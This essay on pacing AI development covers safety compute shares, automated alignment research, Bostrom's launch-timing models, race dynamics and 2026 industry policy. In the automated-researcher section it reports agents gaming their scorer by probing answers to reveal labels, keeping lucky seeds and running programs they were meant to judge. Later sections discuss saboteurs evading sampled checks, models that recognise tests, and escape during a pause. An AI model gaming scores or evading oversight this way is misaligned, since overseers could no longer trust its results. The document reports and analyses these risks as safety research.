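Frontier companies have rarely published the share of compute they give to safety. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Within research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. In its August post, OpenAI promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but didn't give the share of compute for it.

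The amount of compute given to safety can grow even as its share falls, so Anthropic does not necessarily spend less than a third of what OpenAI promised. In the example above, if half of the 1,560 units went to research, 6% of that half would be 47 units, more than twice the 20 that the company had promised. The share is still a better measure of whether safety work is keeping up with capability research, which also speeds up as compute grows.

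Figures from a single week chosen by the company are weak evidence either way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, and that the evaluators will monitor such figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter approach in which each company would log the chip-hours, type of work, user and model for every job it runs, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. An error of six percentage points could not hide the difference between 66% and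 20%, but it could hide a safety programme the size of Anthropic's. Auditors may therefore find it easier to enforce a ceiling on capability research than a minimum for safety.

Companies could also promise a share that rises as AI improves. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the LessWrong user ptd (2026) suggests 25% once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the figure on nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety, and admits that 25% is not enough. The comparison is also rather generous to AI companies, because nuclear engineers know what their safety measures do, while an AI company could use a quarter of its compute for alignment without finding a method that works.

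### What a larger share might achieve

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides a growing supply of compute between capability research, safety research and customers while AI advances rapidly. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe later. A regulator tries to minimise this risk, within limits on how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

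In the baseline version, moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the shift coming early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same shift cuts it to 14%. The first drop is larger in percentage points, but the shift roughly halves the total hazard over the whole period in both cases. By the earlier formula for survival, the hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

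Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays the better services that customers would eventually get. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, and it sacrifices less if finishing the period of rapid progress would greatly improve those services. In the baseline, a policy that takes compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

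Gan also finds little disadvantage in fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. This supports early pledges, provided that companies keep them.

The percentages depend on how quickly safety compute produces useful knowledge, which nobody has measured for the most important problems. If a second year of safety compute were used mainly to repeat the first year's experiments, the hazard would fall much less.

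### AI systems as alignment researchers

There is now direct evidence that AI agents can turn compute into alignment research on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of a central alignment problem: how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves. A weak language model stood in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the superhuman AI. The agents had to train the strong model using only the weak model's error-prone labels, and get it to perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

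The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means that the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

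Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covered running the agents and training the models.

The people were adjusting other researchers' methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. One tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. In a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat inflated, and the results on new problems are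 more informative.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues also adapted one of the agents' leading methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the model's score by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect they did not draw out enough of what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

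Methods from the August study of ten alignment faults carried over better. Chen and colleagues found that, on all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. They also found that the methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for exploiting flawed goals, but only 26% for flattery. Even the larger models were tiny compared with frontier models, so the disappointing result with Claude Sonnet 4 is still the better guide to what might happen at full scale.

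The two studies also give some idea of what people contributed. In April, nine agents each given a different broad direction made faster progress than nine that chose for themselves, because the second group soon crowded into a few approaches. More detailed human instructions made the agents perform worse. In August, starting from an experienced researcher's idea did not help. People seem to have added most by choosing the problem and the measure, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main bottleneck.

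### Fitting decades of research into three months

Supporters of an early handoff often imagine a careful company whose reckless rival is about three months from an intelligence explosion. To deal with that rival safely, the company might have to make advances that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. Making them in three months would require research to go 100 to 500 times as fast.

AI systems could plausibly work that fast. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AI copies that think 50 times as fast as people and work around the clock, which gives them roughly three times as many hours. Under the square-root formula for staff, a hundred times as many workers produce ten times as much. Combining the three factors (50 × 3 × 10) gives roughly 1,500 times the original output.

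The agents could be affordable, too. At April's price of $22 an hour, running 100,000 agents continuously for three months would cost about $4.8 billion, about 6% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. But that price included experiments only on very small models. Experiments on frontier models would cost far more, and some would take weeks no matter how fast the agents think.

Human checking sets a tighter limit. If a fraction f of the work still runs at human speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, the total speed-up is

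speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If people must do 5% of the work, the total speed-up can never exceed 20, however fast the AI is. If the AI does its share 500 times faster than people would (s = 500), the total speed-up is 19.3. Doubling the AI's speed raises that only to 19.6, but halving the human share to 2.5% raises it to 37. At that stage, a company would gain much more from better ways of checking than from more compute for its AI researchers.

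| Share of work at human speed | Maximum speed-up | Minimum time for 25 years of research | Minimum time for 125 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 15 months | 6 years 3 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 0.2% | 500 times | 18 days | 3 months |

To meet the three-month deadline, people could do at most 1% of the smaller workload or 0.2% of the larger one, even if the AI's part took no time. Supporters of an early handoff guess that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, might allow a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one. They therefore want the company to let the AI systems proceed without waiting for human approval. This removes the limit on speed, but also the protection if the systems are secretly misaligned.

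People can check some AI research quickly. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. In the August study, the agents produced more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper before seeing its results, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. But these problems came with a score, which automated much of the checking.

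Checking a random sample would also save time. If people examine 5% of the work, they have a 92% chance of seeing a mistake that appears in 50 separate pieces, but only a 5% chance of seeing the corrupted piece if a saboteur needs to corrupt just one.

Even responding to alarms takes human time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An agent working 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 hours of human work in that hour.

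Preparation uses up some of the same three months. If the company spends one month testing its AI systems before trusting them, the speed-up it needs to fit 25 years of work into the remaining time rises from 100 times to 150. If it spends two months, it needs a speed-up of 300 times. The company might then feel forced to train a faster and more capable model, but training would use up more of its lead, and the new model would be harder to test.

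All of this depends on a guess about how much research is needed. Doing four years of research in three months would require a speed-up of only 16 times, which is possible even if people do 5% of the work. Doing 25 years of research would require about the same speed-up if the company had a lead of about 19 months. An agreement with the rival could make much of the work unnecessary. The case for handing over without human checks is therefore weaker if the task is smaller than its supporters think, or if governments can secure more time.

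### Judging work that has no quick test

Researchers disagree about how much compute can help with research that has no score to optimize. Wen and colleagues are fairly optimistic, suggesting that an instinct for promising ideas may matter less than trying many different ones. They also hope that a general solution to the weak supervisor problem would let AI learn to do research that people can't easily grade. Bowkis and colleagues instead see a danger that AI systems will produce large amounts of persuasive research with the same hidden flaws.

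A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose AI systems produce N research proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the one that looks best. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. On average, the chosen proposal is better than a typical one by

ρ × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is the average height of the best of N random draws. It is about 1.5 for ten proposals and 3.2 for a thousand. A good judge with ρ at 0.9 gains 1.4 standard deviations from ten proposals and 2.9 from a thousand. A poor judge with ρ at 0.2 gains 0.3 and 0.65. Even with a hundred times as many proposals, the poor judge gains less than half as much as the good judge does from ten.

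The April task had a nearly perfect judge, at least until the agents started to cheat, but conceptual alignment research may have a poor one. If the AI also learns what impresses the judge, the highest-scoring proposals may be the most misleading, and extra compute would then make the choice worse.

A company might also improve the judge by using compute to train a larger model with better judgement, but this would use up lead time, and a more capable model may be better at hiding its aims. Running more copies of a weaker model probably would not help much, because it is hard to divide a conceptual problem into pieces that such a model can solve.

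Some supporters of an early handoff therefore want to train AI in conceptual reasoning, so that a smaller model could be trusted with the work. They expect companies to neglect this training, since skill at ordinary AI research makes money and is easier to train. Others worry that training in conceptual reasoning would make an AI more likely to reflect on its own goals and notice where they differ from its developers' goals, or that it would help people plan a coup. The training also requires examples of good conceptual reasoning about alignment, but leading experts often disagree about which arguments are good.

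## How long a delay is worth having, and when should it come?

Delaying superintelligence would give researchers more time to make it safe, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long a delay would be best for people already alive. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means leaving out everyone who might be born later. He does not think this view is the whole of ethics, but he wants to see what it implies.

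Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, who will certainly die without it. Waiting for a better surgeon might make the operation safer, but the patient might die in the meantime.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people must either launch superintelligence immediately or never build it. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

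(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever the risk is below about 97%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the 97% threshold shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. Most people also do not value years of life so evenly. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately.

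### When to stop waiting

People could also launch later, after more safety work. Suppose this work reduces the risk of catastrophe, p, at a steady rate k. If k = 0.1, about a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before launch, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Life expectancy after success is then 1/m1 years.

Waiting one more year lowers the risk by about kp, which is worth kp/m1 years of life to the average person. That person also gets to live through the year itself. But they have a chance m0 of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − p)/m1 years they could have expected from it. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

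kp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

The appendix to Bostrom's paper reaches the same rule by writing expected lifespan as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum.

With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1. At first, waiting a year removes about five percentage points of risk, which adds 70 expected years of life for the average person. It also gives them a 2.5% chance of losing 700 expected years, an average loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. After about nine and a half years, the risk has fallen to 19%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 28 years, so this is the best time to launch.

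In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year it drops to 3.9 years, and at 90% to 1.7, because most of the risk is soon removed. With a starting risk of 50%, no steady rate of progress would justify waiting more than about 9.6 years.

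Bostrom then changes what people are assumed to care about. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years, since the centuries after a launch count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. The results vary far more when safety progress is slow. With progress of 1% a year, the recommendation starts at launching immediately, changes to waiting 29 years with discounting, returns to launching immediately when life after launch is better, and becomes a 4.4-year wait when extra years are worth less.

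The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, again with a 50% starting risk and k at 0.1, someone with ten years left to live would want a launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left would wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

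Ordinary medical progress would favour a later launch. If treatments developed without superintelligence gave people 200 more years of life, the best choice under the rule would be to wait 25 years and launch at a risk of about 4%. Anti-ageing research is therefore a partial substitute for a fast launch, though Bostrom doubts that near-general AI would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years.

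### Counting future generations

The calculation is very different for someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live. A delay of a few decades matters little to them if civilisation could last for millions of years. The main drawback of waiting is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might wipe out humanity first.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, analyses this trade-off. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful superintelligence would remove. The chance that humanity survives both a wait of t years and the launch is

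e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

An extra year of waiting adds about kp to the chance that the launch succeeds, but has a chance h of destroying a future that would have gone well with probability 1 − p. The two balance when kp = h(1 − p), which gives

p = h / (h + k)

If h is 0.1% a year and k is again 0.1, people should launch when the risk falls to 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 39 years. The table applies both standards to the same three launch dates.

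| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected years of life for people now alive | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 899 | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 545 | 95% |

For people now alive, waiting 39 years to launch AI would be worse than launching it today with a 50% chance of extinction, because about 62% of them would die before the launch. For humanity as a whole, waiting would be far better. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by 30 years about when to launch it.

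The longer wait is best only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime. If the background risk were 1% a year, perhaps because weaker AI had made biological weapons easier to build, the best wait would fall to 17 years and the risk at launch would rise to 9%. Binder also assumes that all successful launches are equally good. The best wait would also change if a delay made permanent dictatorship less likely, or gave a dictator time to take over.

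Binder concludes that better safety research could make extinction more likely if governments or companies care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so it would accept a more dangerous launch. Suppose it would launch once the risk fell to 9%, when the best threshold for humanity is 1%. A published safety method that cut the risk from 20% to 8% would then lead the government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

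Bostrom credits several earlier models besides Binder's. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they reduced existential risk. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and the acceptable risk was much higher if AI also helped people live longer. Houlden then extended Jones's model so that a pause could improve safety.

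### How selfish is the calculation?

Most people's concerns lie somewhere between these two standards. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another participant, habryka, points out that earlier generations using the same calculation would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view might deserve some weight within a broader one, and that governments spend much more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. He adds that people may want a later launch for their children's sake, or an earlier one for their elderly parents.

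Even a small concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly near the launch date that maximizes it, so people now alive can make their descendants much safer by giving up a fairly small share of their own expected lifespan. This makes Kulveit's objection serious, because the short delays in Bostrom's results depend on almost nobody being willing to do that.

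### Studying the real system

Bostrom's simpler model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but he thinks progress may surge once developers can study a system that is capable enough to deploy. His more detailed model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until general AI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods that seem likely to work on stronger ones, but they don't know exactly which designs will lead to general AI. In Phase 2, they can run the actual system in a confined setting, look for ways it might fail, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers run out of easy problems, so he divides the pause into four subphases. The table below shows the figures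 from one of his scenarios, and the last column is calculated from a starting risk of 50%.

| Subphase | Main work | Length | Rate at which risk falls | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Probing and reshaping the actual system | 3.6 months | 70% a year | 35% |
| 2b | Further work with help from advanced AI | 1 year | 25% a year | 26% |
| 2c | Harder problems | 5 years | 5% a year | 20% |
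| 2d | Fundamental research or entirely new designs | No limit | 2% a year | Falls very slowly |

The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which is exactly when subphase 2b ends. The basic stopping rule helps explain why. While risk is falling by 25% a year, it is best under this rule to wait until risk reaches 8%. Once risk is falling by only 5% a year, it is best to launch at any risk below 32%. Risk is 26% when this slowdown begins, so launching becomes better than waiting at that point. Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years for the same reason.

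A short pause is still best if we count only people now alive. Under the rule that counts all future generations, with the same four subphases and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best pause would last about 78 years, until the risk from AI fell below 5%. The windfall makes the early part of a pause more valuable, but it does not determine how long the pause should continue after that.

If the windfall is real, people now alive may benefit from reaching general AI sooner. Suppose general AI would normally arrive in five years, during which safety work would reduce the risk by 5% a year. Bostrom finds that, if developers could choose, they should skip those five years, build general AI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. This would raise the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but a person now alive would have a 72% chance of living through both the wait and the launch, compared with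 68% on the slower schedule. Humanity as a whole would do better on the slower schedule, with a 79% chance of survival instead of 74%.

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards general AI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is fair for Phase 1, but Bostrom also recommends a pause that no company has yet shown it would make. A developer that moved quickly but did not pause would take on the higher risk without getting the windfall.

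The two-phase model also leaves out any danger from AI during the pause, except in a version where death rates rise around the time general AI arrives. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before the full release of the models involved. A more capable system might escape while researchers were still collecting the windfall, or sabotage the research it was supposed to help with. Both possibilities make hurrying towards general AI and relying on a pause afterwards more dangerous.

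### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers will learn more about the risk during the pause. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

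A single test can change the risk estimate a lot. The seven possibilities average 50%. Leaving aside any safety work, one pass would lower the average to about 20%, and a second to 12%. Failing the first test would instead raise it to 80%. But such tests are much better at identifying very risky systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

If developers can test the system, the length of the pause depends on the results. In the scenario where general AI arrives after five years of slow safety progress, the expected pause is 1.1 years if the system started with a 1% risk and 5.5 years if it started at 99%. The average pause is 3.2 years, compared with 1.3 years without tests, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk, because developers can launch systems that appear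 safe earlier.

These gains depend on tests that a scheming model cannot recognise as tests. They also depend on developers being willing to act on bad results because, as Bostrom points out, a test has little value if the people in charge will launch regardless of the result.

### Amodei's extra year or two

The idea that time is worth more when researchers have better systems to study also explains why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei did not, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

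Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers had no good way to use the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception and cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believed that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

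The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, align models with human values, learn how the models work internally, and test them more thoroughly. The incidents of 2026 suggest that each of these could help, since Anthropic noticed its models' biased reasoning only on a second look. Amodei also expects the public to need time to debate how to use AI. He is aware that waiting can do harm, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

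Amodei's claim is ambitious. Safety work would have to reduce the risk by 29% a year to halve it in two years, or by 50% to halve it in one. At 10% a year, two extra years would remove only 19% of the risk. Amodei therefore seems to expect safety work to progress about as fast before general AI arrives as it does in the early part of Bostrom's windfall. That is possible, because today's agents already show faults such as cheating and recklessness, but the faults that matter most may appear only in stronger systems.

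*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a more exact condition for choosing between an early pause and a later one of the same kind. In its model, stronger AI can make safety research more productive, but knowledge about older systems loses value as capabilities advance. Suppose each unit of progress makes half of existing safety knowledge obsolete. If a six-month pause today produces one unit of knowledge, and AI then makes three units of progress before it becomes dangerous, only an eighth of that knowledge remains useful. If developers wait until AI is one unit of progress away from danger, and the same pause then produces two units of knowledge, one unit remains useful when AI becomes dangerous, eight times as much as from the early pause.

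*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that pausing early is better than waiting if research is no more productive on stronger systems, or if early knowledge keeps its value. Even when neither condition holds, waiting leaves people less protected in the meantime, and pausing after a stronger system has been built may itself be dangerous. Amodei's argument about 2023 fits the paper's model well, since most of what researchers could have learned from GPT-4 would probably be out of date. It is a weaker argument for waiting any longer, because agents that can break into other companies are already both dangerous and informative to study.

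### What could go wrong with a delay

These models mostly assume that one careful decision-maker controls the launch date. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 20% risk of catastrophe and a rival's has a 40% risk, and that another year of work would lower its own risk to 15%. If there is more than a 20% chance that the rival would launch first during that year, waiting increases the overall risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that this can make the most worried developers race hardest, because the worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more they want to launch before a rival they consider careless. A single planner acting for both sides would not have this reason to hurry.

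Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, which is why Kokotajlo warned that stopping could make a later intelligence explosion faster. If available compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could train with about 14 times as much effective compute after a 1.3-year halt in training, and 56 times as much after a two-year halt. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause could last until people were able to run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and nobody could control them any longer. A slowdown that let capabilities rise in small steps would avoid part of this problem.

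A badly timed pause can also use up political support. Bostrom worries that people who saw nothing useful come of an early pause would be less willing to accept a later one. A temporary pause might also never end. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in another minute. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to gain from a few more decades of safety work, each new group of leaders might choose to wait again. That would be a disaster on his person-affecting view, but much less serious on the view that counts all future generations, provided that the background risk stayed low and people eventually launched the AI.

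The value of k is the hardest to defend, because nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table shows what each rule recommends when that risk starts at 50% and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait counting all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None, launch at 50% risk | 170 years, launch at 9% risk |
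| 0.1 | 9.5 years, launch at 19% | 39 years, launch at 1% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years, launch at 5% | 11 years, launch at 0.2% |

The recommended waits range from nothing to 170 years, so developers cannot use these models to set a date. The models are more useful for judging whether a particular short delay is worthwhile. At a current risk of catastrophe of 20%, postponing superintelligence by six weeks helps people now alive if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.22 percentage points. For someone who counts all future generations, a reduction of about 0.009 points is enough. No existing test can detect such small changes in risk, so developers would have to judge a six-week delay by what their researchers could do with the extra time.

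## Can a slower pace hold when developers are racing?

A delay that would benefit everyone can still look like a mistake to the company that delays, because a less careful rival may use the time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem.

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Once a team wins, only its own safety level matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

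A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e and μ both at 1, neither of which knows how able it or its rival is. Suppose both start at 80% safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.8 points. It also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 0.5 points. Cutting safety therefore pays, and the other team has the same reason to do it. They stop at 50% safety, where the gain and the loss are equal. For n teams, this point is

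s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The two teams end up with a 50% chance of disaster. They would have had the same even chance of winning if both had been completely safe.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
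| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As expected, more teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous. Less expectedly, knowing how capable each team is can also add danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. When every team's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of hostility, which has a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 30% safety at maximum hostility and 60% at half that.

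The dangers shrink if ability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a high μ). Adding teams can then even reduce the danger, provided each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

Real AI companies repeatedly overtake one another, and they can learn from accidents short of a final disaster. They can also make agreements, which the teams in the model cannot. This matters for the result about knowledge, because learning that a rival has kept its promise to slow down could help end a race, even though learning that a rival is close to winning may speed one up.

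### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 commitment to pause development with a weaker one. The company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic now promises to stay in line with the stricter measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

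Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also thought some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

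In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

Anthropic's argument for staying in the race depends on the claim that it is much more careful than the companies that would remain if it left. In the race model, where all teams are alike, a team that dropped out would make everyone safer. Going from three fully hostile teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's ability. Anthropic may be much more careful, but every developer has a motive to believe that about itself.

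On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which let people with very different views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a signatory at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

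The companies' leaders were receptive, partly because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, and that Sam Altman said "we may have to pace" AI development. So by August there was wide agreement that the industry should have a way to slow down, but no agreement about when to use it.

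Amodei wanted to begin using them in September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these proposals.

The White House took a different approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal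 team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for all three.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or standard testing method. None of its four commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the accord as a pacing measure, though auditors who can check a company's monitoring might later be able to check how fast it develops AI.

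### Amodei's five principles

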